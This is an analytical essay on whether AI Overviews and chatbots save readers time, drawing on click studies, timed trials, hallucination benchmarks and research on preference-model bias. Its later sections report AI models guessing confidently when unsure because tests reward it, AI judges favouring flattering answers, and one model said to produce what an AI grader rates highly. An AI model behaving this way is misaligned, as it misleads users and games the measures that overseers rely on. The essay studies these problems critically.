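A reader who skips the check spends 20 seconds plus any time lost later to mistakes. If acting on a wrong answer wastes *L* seconds, the average is 20 + 0.09*L* seconds, which is below 126 seconds as long as *L* is under about 1,180 seconds, or 20 minutes. Someone settling an argument about an actor's age loses almost nothing by being wrong and needn't check. Someone who drives across town to a shop that has already closed may lose 40 minutes and should have checked. If only 1 percent of answers were wrong, the 20-minute threshold would rise to about two and a half hours. The harm from a wrong drug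 dose can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and checking the dose is worthwhile at any realistic error rate.

The same product can therefore save time for one person and waste it for another. If a reader distrusts an overview but reads it anyway, then searches as before, they spend 200 seconds instead of 180.

### What people do after reading an overview

Few readers seem to do the checking that the 126-second figure depends on. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) covers a month of browsing by 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation, record it. About 18 percent of their searches produced an AI Overview. On those pages, people clicked a source cited in the overview on 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 percent. On pages without an overview, they clicked a result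 on 15 percent of visits.

These figures are from March 2025, and the 1 percent may be too low. The researchers reran the searches on 10 and 11 April instead of recording the results pages as people saw them, and noted up to three sources for each overview. Overviews rarely cite exactly the same pages from one day to the next, as Xu and colleagues found a year later, so some people may have clicked on a source that was no longer cited by April. When Pew first published the figures in July 2025, Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as quoted by PPC Land, a trade publication for search marketers.

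The study also can't show that the overviews caused the drop in clicks. Google tends to show them for longer queries and for questions, and someone who asks how many feet are in a mile may not have needed to open a page. The difference persisted when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the query's length and form and each person's habits, but they don't claim that the overviews caused it.

People also ended their browsing session after 26 percent of the pages with an overview, compared with 16 percent of those without. This could mean that more people got their answer and left, or that more of them gave up.

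### Good abandonment

Even before AI answers existed, search companies couldn't tell from click counts alone whether a search had succeeded. When someone looks up tomorrow's weather, reads the forecast on the results page and closes the browser, the search has succeeded without a click, which the industry calls "good abandonment". Someone who finds nothing useful on the page and closes the browser also leaves without a click.

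In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked trained judges to review video recordings and logs of complete search sessions. Each label drew on at least two judgements. Of 1,895 searches without a click, the judges considered 53.2 percent successful and 46.8 percent unsuccessful. They also considered 6.5 percent of the searches with a click unsuccessful. The researchers had deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so the 53.2 percent isn't the success rate for clickless searches in general. But both outcomes were common in the sample, so a missing click can't be assumed to mean that the search saved time or that it failed.

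A program was then trained on the judges' labels to estimate success from behaviour. A person who spends a while on the results page, scrolls little and doesn't rephrase the query has probably found the answer. Long scrolling followed by a reworded query suggests that they haven't. Neither time on the page nor scrolling is strong evidence alone, because people also linger when they are confused. The program classified 68 percent of the clickless searches correctly, compared with 45 percent for an older rule, so even a search company that can see how its users scroll is often wrong about whether they found what they wanted.

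With AI answers, even better tracking won't show whether a satisfied reader was misled. The judges inferred success from what people did, and a reader who believes a false overview and leaves satisfied behaves just like one who believes a true one. Some abandonments judged good are probably errors that nobody has noticed yet. In the time model, these readers spent 20 seconds and will lose *L* later.

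### What happened when researchers hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect of AI Overviews in a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. For the remaining 295, it sent every search to AI Mode. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

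Google produced an overview for about 42 percent of searches. On those searches, people clicked ordinary links an average of 0.38 times per search when they could see the overview and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. With the overview visible, 72 percent of these searches ended without such a click, compared with 54 percent when it was hidden. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches for which Google had no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups, and Sen says the results were consistent.

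The study's findings have changed little since the April draft, which put the reduction in clicks at 38 percent. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) found that overviews cut clicks by 39.8 percent and raised the number of searches without a click by 34.5 percent, according to the abstract of a July talk. PPC Land, describing the June revision, reports 0.37 clicks per search with overviews and 0.62 without.

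Overviews also explain less of the decline in clicks than headlines suggest. UCLA Anderson Review reports an estimate that as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the share of all searches that ended without a click was 60 percent with overviews and 50 percent without them.

Clicks matter a great deal to publishers, but readers may be glad to avoid them. The survey Agarwal and Sen ran at the end of the study is more useful for readers. Participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each on a five-point scale. Both groups gave average scores of about 4, with no measurable difference on any of the three questions.

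That result counts against both sides. If overviews noticeably wasted people's time, those who stopped seeing them should have found information easier to get, and if overviews noticeably saved time, they should have found it harder. Google can't point to the missing clicks as proof that it made searching more convenient, and critics can't assume that the typical user would be happier without overviews.

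A rough calculation suggests that nobody noticed a difference because it came to less than a minute a day, which few people would remember when filling in a survey. People in the normal group made about 98 searches in the two weeks and saw roughly 41 overviews. Hiding the overviews led people to open about 7.6 more pages, or one every other day. Suppose each page would have taken three minutes to read and each overview took 20 seconds. The overviews then saved about 23 minutes of browsing and took 14 minutes to read, a net saving of nine minutes over the two weeks. If each page would have taken only one minute, the overviews added six minutes overall. These reading times are guesses, and whether the overviews saved time depends on them.

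The experiment could have replaced some of this guesswork with data. Before running the experiment reported in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered time spent on the search page as one of their main outcomes, but the April draft gives no result for it. According to PPC Land's account of the revision, the groups didn't differ in how long people spent on the websites they opened or in the share of visits they abandoned within ten seconds. The additional pages that people opened when they had no overview were apparently as useful to them as the others, which undermines the idea that overviews mainly spare readers from bad pages.

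The survey is a limited measure of convenience. It asked about Google Search as a whole, and more than half of the searches had no overview to hide. Some people may have gained while others lost, leaving the average unchanged. Agarwal told Seufert in the interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that people might find searching slightly more convenient and not remember it two weeks later. But he pointed out that the same questions did detect a change in the group that the extension sent to AI Mode.

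People in that group gave much lower scores, by 1.14 points for satisfaction, 1.15 for quality and 0.87 for ease of finding information, according to PPC Land. Many dropped out before the survey, some by uninstalling the extension and others by adding another one that forced Google back to plain web results. Since the survey covered only those who kept AI Mode for the full two weeks, the average reaction was probably worse than these scores.

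This result is better evidence about forcing people to use AI Mode than about how well it serves those who choose it. Agarwal and Sen sent every search there, including those by people who only wanted to reach their bank's website, and a conversation is a slow way to do that. The result supports critics who want an off switch, and it shows that people will go to some trouble to escape an AI answer that gets in their way. Nobody made a similar effort to get the overviews back, but hardly anyone knew they were missing.

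In an article on the revised results, Agarwal and Sen report that an overview's links get about 8 percent of all clicks. Pew's figure of 1 percent is a share of visits instead. For every 100 visits to a page with an overview, Pew recorded one click on a cited source and eight on an ordinary result. Cited sources therefore got about one click in nine, which roughly matches Agarwal and Sen's figure.

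### Timed trials of chatbots

Several researchers have timed people using chatbots. The oldest of these studies, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), also has the clearest result in the chatbots' favour. It randomly gave 90 Americans either a search engine or a question-answering tool built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Five times, each person had to choose between two cars for a delivery business by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Search engine users had to find four measurements and do some arithmetic, while the tool could answer in a single reply. The tool's users took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, and the search engine users took 3.4. On the first four choices, 95 percent of the tool's users and 92 percent of the search engine users chose correctly, a difference small enough to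 be chance.

The fifth choice deliberately included a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up. Of the tool's users, 47 percent chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of those who used the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong measurement asked about it again, although it was oddly small for such a large car. The tool's users rated its reliability about as highly as the search group rated the search engine's.

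If the tool saved as much time on the fifth choice as it did on average, 100 users would have saved a total of 180 minutes and made 46 more wrong choices. That is worthwhile only if a wrong choice does less harm than losing four minutes, and anyone buying a delivery vehicle would consider the harm much greater. On the other four choices, users saved the same time without losing accuracy, but they had no way of knowing on which choices the tool would make them less accurate.

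Spatharioti and colleagues then tried warning people about doubtful figures. In a second experiment with 120 people, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. On a question that the model usually got wrong, 26 percent of people chose correctly without colouring, 53 percent with doubtful figures in red, and 58 percent when the other figures were also coloured green. Most people who saw a warning asked again, which took them a little longer.

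In the time model, a perfect warning of this kind would flag the 9 percent of answers that were wrong, so the reader could check only those and search again. The average time would be 20 + 0.09 × (90 + 180), or about 44 seconds, compared with 126 seconds for checking every answer. The real warning was far from perfect, since over 40 percent of people still chose wrongly. It also won't appear when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

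The published version of *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most advanced OpenAI model available to outside developers at the time of the trial. A chatbot of late 2026 can look up a car's dimensions, so the 47 percent figure is weak evidence of current error rates. Later trials are more relevant, but their results on speed are mixed.

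The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* describes a much larger trial, in which 1,503 Americans were given either ChatGPT or Google and asked to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria. ChatGPT's users were faster, though the institute doesn't say by how much. For the theme parks, where the information was harder to find, 59 percent of ChatGPT's users chose correctly, compared with 39 percent of Google's. Google's users did worse even though more of them visited another website (73 percent, compared with 12 percent of ChatGPT's users).

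The gain in accuracy is uncertain. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment, but lists it among those in which chatbots didn't significantly outperform web search. A cautious reading of both accounts is that ChatGPT's users were faster and no less accurate. The paper reports a similar pattern in two other studies. In one, people did about as well on 24 tasks with Microsoft's Bing Chat as with ordinary Bing, and Bing Chat took less effort. In the other, people who checked claims with a chatbot's help were faster than those who read Wikipedia passages and about equally accurate overall, but they did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.

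Two trials published in the second half of 2026 found that people took longer when they used a chatbot. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to read up on a familiar debate, such as whether pupils should have to wear school uniforms. Half used a search engine, and the others used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The chatbot users spent an average of 479 seconds, while the search engine users spent 329. Afterwards, the two groups could list about the same number of new arguments (2.8 and 2.6) and explained their own opinions equally well.

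The chatbot's users thus spent two and a half minutes longer with no measurable benefit. The researchers suggest that these users may have had to read through the long replies that models tend to give, or may have found the chatbot more engaging. Everyone could stop whenever they liked, so the extra time may have been a choice. The researchers had planned to test learning and looked at time only as an exploratory measure, which is a reason to repeat the study before relying on the result.

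In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 people in New York and New Jersey to search a catalogue of several thousand concerts, plays and sports events for the one they most wanted to attend. One in 20 stood to win a ticket or cash. People who could search only by chatting took 3.57 minutes, while those with ordinary menus and a keyword box took 2.75. The chat-only group was also less satisfied with the event they chose (5.32 out of 7, compared with 5.88). A third group had both the chat and the menus, and did about as well as the group with menus alone.

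The reasons apply beyond concert tickets. Without a menu, people had to guess what the catalogue contained, and they often asked for things it didn't have. Typing requests and waiting for replies also took so much effort that people tended to pick something near the top of the list. Those who already had a particular artist or team in mind did just as well by chatting as with a menu. Replacing a cheap older model with either of two newer ones made no significant difference, but all three worked from the same search results and differed only in how they worded the reply. The task had no right answer, so the trial couldn't measure accuracy.

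| Trial | Task | Minutes with AI | Minutes without | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Choosing between two cars | 1.6 | 3.4 | Equal on routine choices; 47% v 93% correct where the model erred |
| Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions | Choosing a phone or theme park | Faster, no times given | | 59% v 39% correct on theme parks |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Learning about a debate | 8.0 | 5.5 | No difference |
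| Allu and Kagan | Finding an event to attend | 3.6 | 2.8 | Lower satisfaction |

The type of task seems to explain the pattern better than the age of the model. Chatbots saved time when people had a specific question that they would otherwise have had to answer by combining information from several pages. They slowed people down when they wanted to browse, because people can skip what they don't need in a menu or a page of links but have to read a written reply. Four trials with different tools and participants can't establish this, but it fits the finding about people who already knew which artist they wanted. It also suggests that some of the disagreement over slop is between people who use chatbots for different tasks.

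In most of these trials, people could also stop at the first answer. Two studies of students give some idea of how much time a second source adds. In *Search in Transition* (2026), students working on English test problems took about 24 minutes with chatbots alone, 31 with search engines alone and 35 with both. *Rethinking Search* (2025) found the same order on academic problems, at 19, 24 and 30 minutes. In both studies, the students who used both tools were the most accurate. Neither study clearly assigned students to their tools at random, so the most careful students may have preferred to use both. Still, the times suggest that checking a chatbot's answer thoroughly can use up the time the chatbot saved.

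### Other people's time

The trials all measured only the time of the person who asked the question, not the time of anyone who might be sent the answer. Office workers call unreviewed AI text that colleagues send one another "workslop".

Suppose a manager asks a team member how a rival prices its product, and the team member pastes in a chatbot's reply without its links. The manager can read it in 20 seconds, but with no cited page to consult, checking it requires the 180-second search. The total is 200 seconds, longer than if the team member had sent nothing. With a working link, it would be about 126 seconds. Copying the links along with the answer takes the sender a few seconds and saves the recipient more than a minute. A pasted answer can therefore help, but only if the recipient can check it quickly or has good reason to trust that the sender has already checked it.

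Longer documents can waste more time, because the loss grows with the number of readers. Suppose a chatbot saves someone an hour in writing a report, but each reader needs 20 extra minutes to work out what it means and whether it is true. With two readers, the group still saves 20 minutes. With three it breaks even, and with ten it loses more than two hours, although the sender can truthfully say that the tool saved an hour. If the sender instead spends 15 minutes checking and cutting the draft, and each reader then needs only two extra minutes, the ten readers lose 20 minutes in total and the group saves 25.

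## Why models write long, confident answers

A long answer takes longer to read, and a confident wrong one gives readers no hint that they should check it. Developers can cause both problems unintentionally through how they test and train models. Most tests give points only for right answers, so a model can score better by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a model can learn to copy whatever those people tended to pick, including length and neat formatting.

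### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, in January, June and July, when his birthday is in autumn.

Errors like this start in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text, so it can learn the date only by seeing it. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text to estimate how many don't appear at all. If 20 percent appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. The proof assumes that the text contains no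 errors, so a model trained on real text may do worse.

A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a list of known answers and a calculator could answer what it could with those, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up. Developers train models much further after the first stage, partly to reduce hallucination, so we need another explanation for why models still guess.

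One explanation is that developers mark models like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model's best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the guess is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would finish about 20 points ahead of one that always says "I don't know", while giving about 80 wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost a point, each guess would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and the guesser would finish about 60 points behind.

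More generally, let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *k* the penalty for a wrong one. Answering then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which beats the zero points for "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. A penalty of one point makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of three above 75 percent, and a penalty of nine above 90 percent. To set the threshold at some confidence *t*, a tester can charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. (The paper gives the penalty for 75 percent as two, but its own formula gives three.)

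Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its marking guide may put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up material. The researchers argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the best-known tests still reward guessing. They want those tests to penalise wrong answers and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before answering. Otherwise, the instructions don't show whether a model should guess when unsure, and which model scores highest depends on an undisclosed penalty.

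How confident a model should be before answering also depends on the reader. If "I don't know" would lead someone to spend 180 seconds searching, and a wrong answer would lead them to waste 40 minutes (2,400 seconds) driving, the model should answer only if (1 − *p*) × 2,400 is less than 180, where *p* is the probability that its answer is right. This means *p* must be above 92.5 percent. A chatbot usually can't tell how much harm a mistake would do, which is a reason for it to state its confidence along with the answer.

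The argument shows that guessing raises scores on most tests, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from those tests. Tests affect a model only if developers train it to do well on them or choose the version that scores best. Kalai and colleagues do have some evidence that later training makes a model's confidence less accurate. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which show that after the first stage of training, the probabilities it stated on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs.

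### How often each model guesses

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a test that does penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. The model is told that it should answer only if it is confident, and that no answer is better than a wrong one. It can't search the web. A second model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

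The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of replies that weren't fully correct. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its guess rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent. The firm also gives a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. A wrong answer lowers this score as much as a right one raises it, so answering improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right.

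In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but had guess rates of 81 and 64 percent. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

Scores have risen sharply since then. In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, dropping questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on this harder version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), while the best score a year earlier had been 4.8. Guess rates still differ widely between developers. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent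 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

A guess rate of 59 percent means that the model gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it didn't get right. If GPT-6.2 Astra got 65 of 100 questions right, for example, it would have given wrong answers to about 21 of the other 35. The table shows the same calculation for models with enough published figures. Its last two columns are calculated from the others and count partly correct answers as neither right nor wrong.

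| Model | Test version | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 59% | 92% | 38 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Original | 63% | 51% | 19 | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Original | 50% | 15% | 8 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
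| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |

Gemini 4 Argon's guess rate fell from 15 to 4 percent when the firm changed the questions, so figures from the two sets of questions aren't comparable.

A model can answer more questions correctly than other models and still have a higher guess rate, because knowledge and caution are separate skills. Its share of correct answers depends mainly on what it has learned. When it can't answer a question, it can either guess or decline, and even a very knowledgeable model will guess every time if it can't detect that it lacks the answer.

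Guessing also raises a model's accuracy score without adding to its knowledge. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 50 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 50, while the second guesses and gets a fifth of them right. The second scores 60 percent for accuracy, ten points more than the first, but gives 40 wrong answers. Lucky guesses probably explain only a little of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, however. If one in five of their guesses were right, luck would account for about three of the 13 points between them on the original test.

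Which of those two models is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Their net scores were almost equal, at 43 for GPT-6 Astra and 42 for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the same replies would score about 6 for GPT-6 Astra and about 28 for Gemini 4 Argon. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra would win easily. Someone who checks every answer might sensibly choose GPT-6 Astra because it answers more questions, but someone who never checks would do better with Gemini 4 Argon, which is more cautious.

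These rates don't carry over directly to everyday chatbot use, because retrieval can supply facts the model never learned and most people ask easier questions. In Forum AI's news test of May 2026, ChatGPT made by far the fewest errors of four chatbots, though OpenAI's models had high guess rates in Artificial Analysis' results both before and after that test. But ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot that no answer is better than a wrong one. Without that instruction, models may well guess more than they do in Artificial Analysis' test.

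### Why the answers are long and polished

A model could say when it is guessing. "Probably 1911, but I'm not certain" is more useful than a bare date because the reader knows to check it. But a test that checks only for the right year gives no extra credit for the warning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers for developers often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

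Models usually learn such tastes through a preference model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would choose. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, record their choices, and train the preference model to score the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A lead of one point means about 73 percent, and a lead of two means about 88 percent.

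The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the preference model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody could rate that many answers by hand, but using the preference model means that training also rewards its mistakes. Suppose people chose the longer of two answers 55 percent of the time, perhaps because longer answers in the sample happened to be more complete. The preference model may learn to give a small bonus for length itself. The language model can then raise its score on every question by writing more, even when the extra text adds nothing.

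In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested preference models for bias toward five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer with more of one feature, such as extra words that added no information, and then rewrite the result without that feature. They compared these two rewrites, rather than simply comparing long answers with short ones, because long answers may also be better. Both versions had been rewritten, so any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out.

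They made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions on length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The questions on flattery expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Those on vagueness were about language research, where a vague answer is clearly a fault. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority view. They compared these judgements with the scores of four openly available preference models and the choices of three commercial models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

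The models favoured the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1 percent. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases, only modestly better than the roughly 50 percent expected by chance. The pairs left out most of the differences in content that make one answer better than another, so this figure isn't the models' general error rate. Three people's votes are also a noisy measure of what people want.

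The preference models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. The bullet points that some readers complain about may therefore reflect other people's taste. Flattery was mainly a problem with the commercial judges, which chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people.

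Some of the bias was already in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs that the four preference models had learned from, when only one answer had a list, people picked it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4 percent. The models then exaggerated these leanings. On the specially made pairs, the models tended to favor answers with the features (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly disfavored them (−0.12).

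The study is good evidence that training on preferences can produce padded and vague answers, but weaker evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. It covered models from 2024 and 2025, English questions and single replies, and it tested preference models, which score answers, rather than the chatbots trained on those scores. The preference models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use in training may have different biases.

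Marking schemes can also reward length. Suppose a tester lists ten points that a good answer should contain and gives a mark for each. An extra paragraph with a 20 percent chance of covering one of them adds 0.2 marks on average and can't lower the score, like a guess in an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. The reader still has to read the paragraph. Deducting a few marks for length would solve the problem in theory, but a tester who deducts too many will reward models for leaving out things that readers need.

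### What training can change, and what it costs

OpenAI's models show that a developer can cut guessing sharply without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's guess rate on the original test was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its share of correct answers was four percentage points higher. Google had made a similar cut earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro's guess rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Such large changes between successive models suggest that confident guessing is not a permanent feature of programs that predict text.

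The scores don't show which changes in training lowered the rates, so they can't confirm that Kalai and colleagues identified the right cause. The rates also don't always fall. On the newer version of the test, the rate rose from 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Several of the researchers who explained why guessing is rewarded work at OpenAI, so knowing about the incentive evidently isn't enough to remove it.

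Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate of any leading model when it came out in September 2026, but it answered five percentage points fewer questions correctly than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which readers can do without. Others may have been answers that the model had learned but held with low confidence. Gemini 4 Carbon then answered ten percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, while its guess rate rose only from 4 to 11 percent. This more than made up for the lost correct answers, but Carbon also gave about three more wrong answers per 100 questions than Argon.

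Any model that declines questions when it has low confidence will withhold some right answers. If it declines 100 questions on which its best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right, it withholds 20 right answers and avoids 80 wrong ones, which most readers would accept. If the chance is 70 percent, it withholds 70 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, and people will soon complain that the chatbot is useless. A model can decline the right questions only if it can estimate how likely it is to be correct. A developer who only trains it to say "I don't know" more often will get fewer errors but also fewer useful answers.

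Artificial Analysis now also counts guessing in its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on its knowledge test makes up 10 percent of the index, and not guessing makes up 5 percent. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines the other 400. One more right answer adds 10/1,000, or 0.01 points, to its index score. One wrong answer raises its guess rate by 1/400 and lowers its score by 5/400, or 0.0125 points. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score 1.25 times as much as a right one raises it, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than about 56 percent confident.

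This is the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues asked for, in a ranking that developers care about, but it covers only a small part of the index. HLE-Diamond, a second question-and-answer test in the index, has a weight of 10 percent and counts only correct answers, so a wrong guess there still scores no worse than no answer.

Developers' own figures can be quite different. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2 percent later the same day, Fortune (2026) reported. It also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. These rates measure something different from Artificial Analysis' 51 percent, which is based only on the questions the model failed to answer correctly. Both sources agree that GPT-6 Astra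 was better than its predecessor, but anyone who quotes one of the numbers as "the hallucination rate" should say which it is.

Progress on style is harder to measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove preference models' biases toward jargon, padding and other features by retraining the models on new pairs of answers. Each pair ranked the answer people had originally chosen above the rejected one, to which the researchers had added one of these features. The share of cases in which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, and the models did about as well as before on a general test of preference models.

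The results behind the average varied by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery, because the retrained models penalised these features more than people did. The small gain on length is discouraging for readers whose main complaint is padding. It may be difficult to teach a program which words are unnecessary, since readers differ on which sentences they need.

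Answers can also leave out too much. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of software questions because it more often left out key facts. The firm didn't report whether the model's answers were also shorter. Omissions were also the main reason AI Overviews lost accuracy points in the Northwestern health audit. To shorten answers without losing what readers need, developers have to cut unnecessary sentences, which a length limit won't identify.

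Artificial Analysis has also begun to score style with its new AA-PersonalityBench, which rates 30 traits in a model's writing and includes the use of filler and generic language among its measures. If developers compete on that score, they will have a reason to cut filler. But the benchmark relies on judges, and the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were biased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one blogger's impression, but it fits what we would expect from a model trained to please a biased judge. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in later releases.

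## How well readers judge AI answers

Researchers have mostly studied bad writing and wrong facts separately. People who complain about slop often treat them as one problem, as though a reader who notices bad writing will also notice wrong facts. Some researchers have asked what makes people call a text slop, or whether people like a text less once they think a model wrote it. Others have given people wrong answers and counted how many they believed.

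### What professional editors call slop

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) reports how 19 experts, most of them in language technology, machine learning or writing, defined slop. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers grouped the experts' complaints into seven faults: low density (many words, little information), irrelevance, factual error, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Poor structure includes repetition and formulaic layouts, and bias includes taking no view where the reader needs one.

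Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then read news articles and short answers to real search queries. The researchers told them that a text isn't slop just because AI wrote it, and that people can write slop too. People had written some of the news articles. For each text, the editors first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and named the faults.

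The editors often highlighted the same passages, with an overlap of 64 to 80 percent between pairs. That figure is slightly inflated because a text counts as a perfect match if neither editor marked anything in it. One editor also marked only 3.7 passages per news article on average, while another marked 12.6, enough to cover many of a colleague's choices.

The editors barely agreed on which whole texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

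κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappas for the three pairs of editors were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On average, the editors called 36 percent of texts slop. Two editors who each labeled 36 percent of texts slop at random would agree on 54 percent of them, with both calling 13 percent slop (0.36²) and neither calling 41 percent slop (0.64²). At these rates, the three kappas correspond to agreement on roughly 48, 54 and 59 percent of texts.

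Agreement was also low, at 0.07 to 0.21, on a measure that copes better than kappa with rare labels. Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa can understate agreement when a label is rare, but a label that applies to a third of the texts isn't very rare. Agreement was somewhat better on news alone. Only ten of the texts that all three editors read were answers to questions, so the study gives little evidence of how much people agree on those.

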